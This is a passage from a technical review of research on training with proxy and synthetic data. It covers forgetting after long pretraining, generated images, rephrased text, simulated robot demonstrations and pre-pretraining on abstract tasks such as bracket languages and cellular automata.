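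The experiments with noise and quantisation favour fragility as the explanation. Both did more damage after longer pretraining, even though neither has a target task or a minimum of its own. Distance still matters, because it determines how much fine-tuning has to change the weights. In the formula behind the invented table, a mismatch between the tasks increases the distance, and fragility increases the sharpness. In Watts and colleagues' smaller models, SAM helped least with the instruction dataset, and they suggest this is because that dataset most resembles the pretraining text. In OLMo-2-1B, however, SAM reduced forgetting by a larger percentage on the instruction dataset than on either mathematics dataset, so this explanation may not hold for larger models.

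Fragility explains forgetting better than it explains ossification. An ossified model fails to learn the target well even with plenty of data, but Rofin and colleagues found that the features of sharper models change more during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues' results also concern how well a model learns the target, so they may have more in common with ossification than with forgetting.

Whether forgetting counts as harm depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants a network only to find tumours loses nothing if the network forgets how to recognise everyday objects. Forgetting can even be useful. Rofin and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks in which high learning rates removed inherited features that the target didn't need. But a chat assistant has to answer questions about many subjects that its fine-tuning data barely cover. For an assistant, the fine-tuning loss is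 only a proxy for the target loss, and a model can lower it while getting worse at answering those questions.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these findings come from models that are small by current standards.

| Finding | Largest model in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Pretraining ends worse than random weights (ossification) | Small Transformers, most clearly at 1 million parameters |
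| Longer pretraining lowers scores after fine-tuning | 1 billion; absent at 7 billion up to 3 trillion tokens |
| Forgetting jumps when the pretraining learning rate falls | 3 billion |
| A constant learning rate gives a worse pretrained model but a better fine-tuned one | 8 billion |
| SAM reduces forgetting | 1 billion |
| The best weight decay differs before and after fine-tuning | 1 billion; the same at 4 billion |

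At larger model sizes, the evidence is strongest for the effect of learning-rate decay. There is much less evidence for catastrophic overtraining, where a model pretrained for longer does worse than an earlier checkpoint. The negative result at 7 billion parameters is not decisive. The 1B model began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens are only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would start to decline at around 17 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, so the question matters for models already in use. The later experiments with 8B models compared learning-rate schedules or measured sharpness, and none tested whether fine-tuned performance falls beyond some amount of pretraining text.

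Long pretraining can be worthwhile even when it makes fine-tuning harder. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares two ways to use a fixed amount of computation for training a model and sampling its answers. One is to train a larger model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual recommendation for the lowest pretraining loss. The other is to train a smaller model for much longer and sample more answers to each question. The best small, overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning on three sets of science questions. Fine-tuning did reduce the optimal amount of overtraining, which fits the evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

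## Experiments with synthetic data made to imitate the real task

A developer who is short of target data can try to manufacture more. An image generator can produce labelled pictures, a language model can write training text, and a simulator can record a robot doing the job it will later do in a factory. The task stays the same and only the source of the examples changes, so one might expect the proxy's minimum to lie close to the target's. In practice it can lie far away, and more realistic-looking examples don't always bring it closer. (Abstract synthetic sequences, which don't imitate anything, come in the next section.)

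### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models, released between 2022 and 2025, as sources of training data. They had each model generate 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 pictures and tested it on new pictures from the same model and on real photographs. The table lists six of the 13 models.

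| Source of the training pictures | Released | Accuracy on new pictures from that source | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

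The network trained on Qwen-Image pictures is almost perfect on the proxy task but gets nine in ten real photographs wrong. Its high score on generated pictures it had never seen rules out both a poor fit and simple memorisation. Training found a very good minimum of the proxy loss, but the target loss there is terrible. Training on real photographs led to different weights, with a target error of 27%.

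The two tasks don't conflict. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that a network trained on real photographs classifies generated pictures comparatively well, so one set of weights can do fairly well on both. In terms of the domain adaptation bound, the joint error is moderate and most of the extra error on real photographs comes from the divergence. But training on generated pictures doesn't favor the weights that work on both. If every generated goldfish is bright orange and in the middle of the frame, a network can classify them all correctly without learning what a goldfish looks like from above in a murky pond.

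A developer could not have spotted the problem from the proxy score. For seven of the 13 generators, the trained network was more than 94% accurate on that generator's own pictures, but accuracy on real photographs ranged from 9.9% to 38.9%. Object detection showed the same pattern. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures scored 25.5 AP on generated pictures and 11.9 on real ones, while those trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 69.5 on generated pictures and 3.1 on real ones. Detectors trained on real photographs scored 20.2 on real photographs.

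### Why newer generators did worse

The oldest generator was the most useful and the newest was the least, but the decline between them was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than either of the full-length models from 2023, and some of the worst results came from "turbo" versions, which generate an image in four steps instead of fifty.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of this to a loss of variety. Newer models follow prompts more closely and produce more attractive pictures, but for a prompt as open as "goldfish" they tend to produce the same composition each time, with a sharp object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. The team measured variety by coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture close to them in the feature space of another network. Higher coverage generally accompanied higher accuracy on real photographs.

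In another test, a language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators worked from those descriptions. Coverage and accuracy both rose, especially for the models that had done badly with bare class names. The newer generators can therefore produce varied pictures when prompted for them. But the descriptions came from the same photographs that the generated pictures were meant to replace, so this is a best case, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge.

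Descriptions did little to fix the second fault, texture. The team trained one network on depth maps, which keep shapes but discard colour and texture, and another on patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show shapes. The disadvantage of generated pictures was much smaller for depth maps than for patches, and detailed descriptions barely helped the network trained on patches. Fine detail generally transferred worse than broad areas of light and dark.

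One possible cause is the autoencoder, which compresses pictures into the form the generator works with and then expands them again. Passing real photographs through an autoencoder and training on the results lowered accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 37% for networks that saw only the fine detail. So the autoencoder damages texture. But the autoencoders from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did about equal damage, so they can't explain why the newer model did so much worse.

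These networks never trained on real photographs, so the results apply to models used without fine-tuning on real data. Weights learned from Qwen-Image pictures might still be a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also chose each network's final checkpoint by its loss on generated pictures, and using the loss on even a small set of real photographs might have led to a better choice.

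### Retrieved photographs as a baseline

Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, so its pictures can't carry more information about that collection than the collection itself does. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared generated pictures with real ones retrieved from LAION-2B, either by searching the captions for class names or by looking for images and captions similar to a description of the class. This was a stricter test than earlier studies had often used. They had compared pictures generated for the task with real pictures on every subject, which gave the generated ones the advantage of being more relevant to the task.

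The team fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, on either generated pictures or retrieved photographs, and then trained a simple classifier on the target task's labelled examples. Without this fine-tuning, CLIP reached 64.9% accuracy at recognising aircraft models. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. On all five tasks, retrieved photographs matched or beat generated pictures, even when there were more generated pictures. On ImageNet, generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy.

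The gain of 3.8 points on aircraft is real, but the retrieval baseline shows that most of the useful information in the generated images was already available, in better quality, in the generator's training set. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was not especially poor, since it ranked best of the 13 in the later study. Retrieval requires access to the training set, however, and Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain useful when that set is private or too large to download.

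### Rephrased web pages and synthetic textbooks

Synthetic text has done better, provided that developers mix it with real text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter language model produced the synthetic text in three forms:

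- **High-quality rephrasing.** The model rewrote a web page in the style of Wikipedia.
- **Question-and-answer rephrasing.** It turned a page into a list of questions with answers.
- **Textbooks.** It drew up an outline for a ten-chapter book on a subject taken from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises.

The target was the average loss on 14 kinds of English text, including legal documents, novels and film subtitles, together with a set of Wikipedia articles. The table compares billion-parameter models to the same models trained on web pages alone.

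| Synthetic text | On its own | 67% of the mixture | 33% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality rephrasing | No clear gain | Better | Better |
| Question-and-answer rephrasing | No clear gain | Better | Better |
| Textbooks | Much worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

When a third of the training data was rephrased text, a model reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth as much training at the larger data budgets. In a finer search over proportions, with models of up to a billion parameters, the best share of high-quality rephrased text was consistently around 30%. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. Larger models did less well with synthetic text, as the advantage of the 33% textbook mixture over web pages seemed to shrink with model size.

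A stronger generator didn't necessarily produce better training text. Rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one. But a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its high-quality rephrasings were consistently worse. As with pictures, the quality of individual examples poorly predicts their value for training.

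### Why a mixture can beat both of its sources

Adding a third of a bad source improves a better one partly because cross-entropy loss severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that then occurs.

Suppose half the words in the target text are common in textbooks and the other half, such as names, slang and foreign words, are rare there. Web pages are 30% textbook words, 50% other words and 20% junk, such as menus and link labels. Textbooks are 99% textbook words and 1% other words. If a model learns only how common each group is, its loss on the target is the average of −log(0.3) and −log(0.5) after training on web pages, and of −log(0.99) and −log(0.01) after training on textbooks.

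| Training text | Probability of textbook words | Probability of other words | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| One third textbooks | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Two thirds textbooks | 0.76 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| Textbooks only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The invented numbers give the same order as the real experiment. When textbooks make up a third of the data, they replace some junk with useful text, and the web pages still supply enough of the other words. At two thirds, the other words become too rare.

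Kang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in every source. Some words that were frequent in the test sets were rare or missing in one training set or another, and the models had high losses on them. But word frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because plain web pages had the frequencies closest to the test sets and the mixtures still did better. Presumably the synthetic text also helped because it was more coherent than the average web page.

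Rare knowledge is the most likely to be missing from synthetic text. When a language model generates text, the usual sampling settings discard its least likely continuations, and a finite sample misses more of them. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised case in which facts are ranked from most to least common, the fact at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), and synthetic data contain only the first k facts. If a share π of the training examples is real, learning goes through three phases. The model learns the common facts until it has seen about k^β examples. Progress then stalls, and resumes after about k^β/π examples, when the model has seen enough real examples of the rare facts.

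With k = 100 and β = 2, and ignoring constants, the stall begins at about 10,000 examples. It ends at about 15,000 if two thirds of the data are real, at about 100,000 if a tenth are real, and never if none are. This is a good argument against using synthetic data alone. It doesn't explain why a mixture should beat real data alone, because the synthetic data in the model are a cut-down copy of the real data, with no advantage to make up for what is missing.

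The comparison with unfiltered web pages doesn't show how much of the speed-up depends on generating new text. Kang and colleagues describe high-quality rephrasing as similar to aggressive filtering, and a developer could simply filter the web pages. The study has no baseline trained on filtered pages, which would be the textual equivalent of retrieving photographs from LAION-2B. The team also measured loss rather than performance on practical tasks. Because they examined only one round of training on generated text, their results don't settle the worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse from one generation to the next.

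### The simulation gap in robotics

Real robot data are scarce because someone has to operate the robot to collect them. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The simulation gap, which they call the reality gap, is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's scores in the two.

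The simulation gap has two main parts. First, the same action can have different consequences in simulation and in reality. Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, simplify contact between surfaces, and ignore the drop in battery voltage under load, which makes real motors weaker than simulated ones. Second, the same situation can look different to the sensors, for example because the simulated lighting is wrong.

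Training can make the effect of these errors worse because it rewards policies that exploit them. A policy that scores well in simulation by exploiting a flaw in the physics has reached a minimum of the proxy loss that exists only in the simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy can be robust to the remaining differences. A small gap between simulated and real performance isn't enough to show that a policy works, since a policy that fails in both settings has a gap of zero.

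Domain randomisation is meant to produce robust policies by varying the simulator instead of perfecting it. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the method well known with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, in which they trained networks to locate simple shapes on a table from a single camera image. They randomly changed the textures, lights, camera position and clutter for every training picture, without trying to make the pictures realistic. They hoped that, with enough variation, the network would handle real images as one more variation. The method addresses missing support, where the training data doesn't cover the target distribution. Developers who can't specify that distribution exactly widen the training distribution until it probably includes it.

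The networks located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, without training on any real pictures of the task. Networks that started from random weights usually did as well as those that started from ImageNet weights. The error on simulated training pictures was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, though, so randomisation narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance but didn't close it. Randomisation also still requires careful modelling. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually first calibrate the simulator against the real equipment, so that random variations around the calibrated settings cover real conditions.

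### Training on simulated and real demonstrations together

If a few real demonstrations are available, developers can mix them with simulated ones. This is called co-training, and it minimises

α × (loss on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (loss on real data)

where α is the share of simulated examples. In the one-weight example, adding a proxy to the target loss left a permanent error. There, however, the target loss was known exactly. With ten demonstrations, the loss on real data is itself a poor stand-in for success on the real robot, and the distortion from the simulator can be the smaller evil.

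In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how simulated demonstrations affect a robot arm's ability to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. They trained policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, with and without up to 2,000 simulated ones. With 10 real demonstrations, co-training raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 2 to 14, and with 50, from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained only on real data already succeeded in every trial, so adding simulated data could not raise that number. Mixing the two sources also worked better than pretraining on simulation and then fine-tuning on real data, which is some evidence for joint training when the proxy and the target share a task.

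To run more trials, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting. Doubling the simulated data cut the error in the predicted actions by about 18%, while doubling the "real" data from the second simulator cut it by about 33%. Adding simulated data eventually stopped improving the success rate unless they also added "real" data. Their explanation is that the policy mostly imitates the "real" demonstrations and uses the simulated ones for situations the "real" ones don't cover, so more simulated examples are redundant once those situations are covered.

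The gains extend to other tasks. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six tasks, including pouring and putting objects away, on a robot arm and a humanoid, with 20 or 50 real demonstrations per task.

| Training data | Average success | Average without the door task |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Real and existing simulations of other kitchen and tabletop tasks | 76.8% | 72.2% |
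| Real and simulations built to resemble the task | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| All three | 83.2% | 79.8% |

On one task, closing a cupboard door, success rose from 10% to 100%. The last column excludes this task, which reduces the overall gain from 38 points to 27. Even simulations not designed for these tasks helped a good deal.

For a task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, training on 99% simulated examples gave the best success rate, 95%. A half-and-half mixture did worse, and raising the simulated share to 99.9% lowered the success rate to 60%. Evidently, a very small weight on the real data is enough to keep the policy near the target, but below that weight the policy drifts towards the minimum of the simulated loss.

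Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, also tested policies trained on simulation alone, which makes their experiment easier to interpret. A humanoid had to move an object from one deep bin to another. π0, a large policy already pretrained on other robot data, succeeded within three attempts in 75% of trials after training on simulation, 70% after 35 real demonstrations and 95% after both. ACT, a policy without that pretraining, succeeded in 25%, 60% and 80%. Both policies did best when trained on both kinds of data. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so π0's 75% and 70% differ by a single trial.

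### Which differences from reality matter

Wei and colleagues used their second simulator to vary the gap between the two. The policy improved by 15.5% when both simulators had the same physics, but got slightly worse when they had the same appearance. Larger visual differences also made the policy worse.

The reason is that the policy has to distinguish the two simulators. If the block slides differently in each, the right push also differs, and a policy that receives identical images can't produce both pushes. Removing the visual difference therefore raised the joint error, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with shifted inputs. Two further tests support this explanation. Giving the policy the simulator's identity directly restored its performance, and identical appearance helped when the physics already matched. In practice no simulator looks exactly like reality, and better rendering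 usually helps. Maddukuri and colleagues found that failing to match the camera's position lowered success from 67% to 56% on one task and from 95% to 70% on another.

Simulated demonstrations can also differ from real ones in how the robot moves. Human operators hesitate and take detours, while a motion planner goes straight for the object. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (October 2026), Liu, Kim and colleagues varied the style of movement separately from the fidelity of the simulated world. Their robot hand had to pick objects from a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour.

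The team built the accurate simulated world by calibrating the cameras, measuring the positions of the equipment and fitting the simulated motors to recordings of the real ones. They built the inaccurate world using nominal values and a tape measure. They produced human-like behaviour by adapting recorded human demonstrations to new object positions and belt speeds, and used a planner without human examples to produce the other behaviour. Each of the four combinations of world and behaviour supplied about 1,500 simulated episodes, which they added to the same 100 real demonstrations. They then ran 50 real trials per policy, 26 of them under conditions absent from the real demonstrations, such as red lighting, a faster belt or new objects.

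| Simulated data | Successes in familiar conditions (of 24) | Successes in new conditions (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 26 (52%) |
| Inaccurate world, planned motion | 18 | 11 | 29 (58%) |
| Inaccurate world, human-like motion | 20 | 14 | 34 (68%) |
| Accurate world, planned motion | 21 | 17 | 38 (76%) |
| Accurate world, human-like motion | 23 | 20 | 43 (86%) |

On average, the accurate world added 18 percentage points and human-like motion added 10. The accurate world helped more in new conditions (23 points) than in familiar ones (12.5), which fits the idea that policies rely on simulated experience where they lack real demonstrations. In one trial, the robot approached an object as a human would, missed it, and then sped backwards along the belt to catch it, as the planner would have done. The team had discarded failed human attempts, so the real data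 contained few recoveries to imitate.

In the table, human-like motion added five successes in both the accurate and the inaccurate simulated world, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to matter mainly in the inaccurate one. They suggest that even their accurate world wasn't accurate enough. In a follow-up with more realistic images, policies trained on human-like and on planned motion each succeeded in 17 of 24 trials. This agrees with their prediction, but the follow-up used only 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations, and showing that two policies are equally good would take many more trials.

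The evidence is strongest for the largest differences. The 95% confidence interval for the best combination doesn't overlap with those for real data alone or the worst combination, but many of the other intervals overlap. The experiment covers only one task, and the accurate world improved both the images and the physics, so the results don't show which mattered. Liu and colleagues cite another study in which rendering mattered more than the details of contact, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues found for pushing a block.

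The difference between the best and worst simulated data shrank from 28 points to 10 with a larger policy that had already trained on other robot tasks. That policy succeeded in 45 of 50 trials when trained on 100 real demonstrations and the best simulated data, and in 41 when trained on 1,000 real demonstrations and no simulated data.

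## Experiments with synthetic tasks that do not resemble the real one

Unlike simulated robots and generated web pages, some synthetic data aren't meant to resemble anything real. A language model can spend its first few hundred training steps on strings of brackets or grids of changing numbers, and then learn English faster than a model that starts on English from random weights. Researchers call this phase pre-pretraining, because ordinary pretraining on text follows it. The proxy task can only be a starting point, since a model that predicts brackets is useless on its own.

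### Three kinds of abstract data

A short program can produce these data in any quantity. The model learns to predict the next symbol, just as it later predicts the next word.

| Task | Short sample | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ( [ ( ] ) ) | Every bracket closes, but pairs of different types may cross |
| Set | 7 3 7 5 3 → 7 3 5 | The second part repeats the first without duplicates |
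| Cellular automaton | 00010000, 00101000, 01000100 | The same rule turns each state into the next |

In k-Shuffle Dyck, k is the number of bracket types. In the automaton sample, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a larger version, a 12 × 12 grid whose cells take ten possible values. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, and it changes with each sequence, so the language model can't memorise it and has to work it out from the earlier states. Lee and colleagues removed the most repetitive sequences, which were those that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

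### Early gains

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a billion-parameter model on formal languages, such as the bracket-matching language k-Shuffle Dyck, before pretraining it on natural language. The model reached the same final loss as one trained only on natural language, with 33% fewer tokens. They attributed the gain to a grammatical prior, meaning that learning to match brackets prepares a model for phrases nested inside other phrases.

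Lee and colleagues pre-pretrained language models on 164 million tokens of cellular automaton data. In models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, this lowered the final perplexity on web text, mathematics and code by 4–6%, and the models matched models that skipped this step up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than pre-pretraining on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Gains on practical tasks were smaller. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

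Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, needed even less synthetic data. After at most about 10 million tokens of simple tasks such as sorting or removing duplicates, small models reached their usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. A model with 1.3 billion parameters still needed only 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. In tests on two-layer networks, shuffling the symbols within each synthetic sequence eliminated the gains. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, mostly eliminated them too.

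In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used logical derivations as synthetic data. They point out that most earlier studies were small. That left open whether a larger model, or one trained on far more text, would learn the same things without synthetic pretraining.

### Larger models and more text

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on about a billion tokens of synthetic data (500 steps) and then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary data (10,000 steps). The ordinary data came from one of four mixtures. C4 is entirely web text. Marin is 93% web text, with some code and mathematics. SmolLM3 (80% web text) and OLMo3 (77%) contain more code and mathematics, and OLMo3 also includes many academic papers.

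The table shows how much k-Shuffle Dyck changes the average score over ten benchmarks, in percentage points. The benchmarks cover reading, science questions, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Each figure is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

| Mixture | 500M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
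| OLMo3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

Nine of the twelve pairings gained at least 0.6 points, and the gain did not shrink as the models grew. Most results come from a single run, but the team repeated the 3B model on Marin with two more random seeds and got gains of 1.9 and 1.7 points.

A model with pre-pretraining takes 500 more steps than one without, so the team also trained a control model on more ordinary text for those steps. The control's average score was within 0.4 points of the ordinary model's at every size. Models pre-pretrained on K-Shuffle Dyck beat the control in ten of the twelve pairings, by about a point on average, so the extra steps don't explain the gain.

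The advantage also lasted through longer training. With 100 billion tokens, the 3B model was still 1.6 points ahead on C4 and 1.2 ahead on Marin. On Marin, it scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The claim that pre-pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens, while using about one billion, is based on this comparison. On C4, the pre-pretrained model scored 55.2 and the ordinary model 55.9 at the same points, so the saving was less than 21 billion. The 7B model, which the team trained only on Marin, gained 0.6 points on average and 1.0 at its last checkpoint, after 75.5 billion tokens.

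*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The benefit of synthetic data, including brackets and cellular automata, shrank as the amount of real text grew. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on them several times beat every synthetic curriculum.

### Where the gain disappeared

Pre-pretraining didn't help on OLMo3 at 1B or 3B, and there is no obvious reason for this in the data's composition. When Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, lowering its web share to that of OLMo3, the 3B model still gained 2.0 points. However, the OLMo3 models barely improved with size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, the ordinary model scored 35.0% at 1B and 35.2% at 3B on OLMo3, compared with 41.6% and 47.4% on Marin. Whatever kept the larger OLMo3 models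 from improving may also have prevented pre-pretraining from helping them.

Removing all web text from Marin, which left 82% code and 18% mathematics, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2. With web text alone, the gain was 1.5 points. Pre-pretraining may still help a model learn code. All ten benchmarks are in English, and a model trained almost entirely on code and mathematics is probably poor at them whatever its starting point. Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measured the loss on code itself, and both found gains.

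### Grammar or retrieval

If training on brackets teaches a model something about grammar, it should improve the model's score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. K-Shuffle Dyck raised the average BLiMP score in nine of the twelve pairings, but only the 1B model on OLMo3 had a gain (4.1 points) larger than its own variation between checkpoints. By the same standard, ten pairings had a reliable gain on the ordinary benchmarks, but the average for the 1B model on OLMo3 fell.

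Jiang and colleagues found higher BLiMP scores in their 1.3B model, 75.5% against 73.2%. But their synthetic task, merging two lists, has no nested structure, so the gain isn't good evidence for a grammatical prior. It may also be noise. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' pairings, BLiMP scores showed a gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but a loss of 0.3 points when averaged over six checkpoints.

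Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that pre-pretraining instead improves long-range retrieval, the ability to find something specific much earlier in a text. They measured this with passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. A model that can look back at the first list should predict the second one well. K-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss on these passages in all twelve pairings, and reliably in seven. The benchmark gains were also largest for predicting the last word of a passage, which depends on the earlier text.

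They then compared four synthetic tasks at 3B, averaging over the mixtures. MP-Struct Core is another bracket language, with markers that show which brackets belong together.

| Pre-pretraining task | Benchmark average | BLiMP | Loss on passages with repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
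| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Cellular automata have no brackets or nesting, but they helped about as much as k-Shuffle Dyck. Like the bracket languages, they require the model to look up particular earlier positions. A closing bracket has to match an opening one, and a cell's next state depends on the cells around it in the previous grid. Set, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, requires only a running record of which symbols have appeared, not their positions.

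Other experiments give some support to the retrieval explanation. Lee and colleagues looked for induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many heads with the matching behaviour this requires as models with random weights. Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to find one value among 30 labelled ones. Pre-pretraining on nested brackets raised accuracy from 11% to 98%, but brackets that cross, as in k-Shuffle Dyck, gave little or no gain.

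The evidence for retrieval is weaker than the evidence against grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the loss over each whole passage, not just the second list, so a model that had become better at English in general would also have a lower loss. In one of the three runs of the 3B model on Marin, the loss on these passages rose slightly, but the benchmark gain was still 1.9 points. On OLMo3, the 3B model's loss on them fell without any benchmark gain.

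Set's failure could also have other explanations, because Set was one of the most helpful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used inputs of at most 64 symbols and a few million tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 numbers and about a billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found that Set helped most after a moderate amount of training and less once the model was very good at it. When they transferred only the attention layers, which draw information from earlier symbols, from a network trained on Set, accuracy on the retrieval test rose from 11% to 89%. Set can evidently teach something useful for retrieval, so the harm in the larger experiment may have come from too much training on it.

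### Likeness to the target

A classifier could perfectly distinguish bracket sequences from English, so the divergence in the domain adaptation bound is as large as it can be. But that bound doesn't cover further training, and these models then train on billions of tokens of text, where they can learn words and facts. To be useful, pretraining on brackets only has to teach the model some operation that text also requires and that the model would learn slowly from text alone.

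Judging a proxy by its resemblance to the target can therefore mislead in both directions. Generated photographs that looked real taught a classifier almost nothing about real ones, while cellular automata, which look nothing like English, prepared models for it better than more English did. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites similar results across other domains, with formal languages helping image models and music helping language models. (A later section describes a control of this kind in physics, where the pretraining task was a non-physical operator.)

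Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, tested more directly whether resemblance to the target task helps. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates synthetic data. After each rewrite, they trained a small network on the new data and then on the target task, and kept the rewrite only if the target result improved. The programs they kept did not generate a significantly larger share of data resembling the target than the ones they rejected. In one search, the target task was planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The resulting networks solved 21.6% of the puzzles when the language model had access to examples of the task and 19.6% when it had access only to the scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Networks without synthetic pretraining solved none.

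A synthetic task that does not look like the real one may still help more if the two are similar in complexity. Lee and colleagues found that automata of intermediate complexity worked best for code, while more complex ones worked best for web text, which is harder to compress than code.

The proxy loss is no better a guide to performance on the real task than resemblance is. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a network's final loss on the synthetic data did not predict its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Pretraining on abstract data can also make results worse. These tiny networks, with 0.69 million parameters, did slightly worse on three of four datasets when pretrained on data from the *Procedural Pretraining* generators than with no pretraining. On one of the three, however, the difference was well within the variation between runs.

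### Random pixels and faster memorisation

Even data with nothing to learn can speed up later training. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, gave every CIFAR-10 photograph a random label and measured how long a small convolutional network took to memorise the labels. Networks that first made a few passes through images of randomly coloured pixels needed fewer passes in total, counting both stages, than networks trained only on the photographs.

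Part of this effect comes only from the scale of the weights. The weights in the network's last layer grew about 14-fold during training on random pixels. When Yu and Guth kept only that layer and shrank its weights back to their original size, the benefit disappeared. As in diagonal networks, larger weights made learning faster. The earlier layers also carried a benefit, but shrinking their weights did not remove it. This second benefit depends on the pattern of the weights, including how they vary together.

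By design, the experiment measures only how quickly a network fits its training data, not how well it does on new data. The labels are random, so nothing in a photograph predicts its label. Even a network that has memorised every training label can only guess on a new photograph, whatever weights it started from. Faster memorisation could even be a disadvantage on real data with some wrong labels.

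Learning speed has a different meaning in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where a model that learned faster was better at predicting new text. Their language models go through the text only once, so they can't lower their loss by memorising passages they will see again. Lee and colleagues also measured the gains on text held out from training.

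## Experiments with auxiliary tasks trained alongside the target

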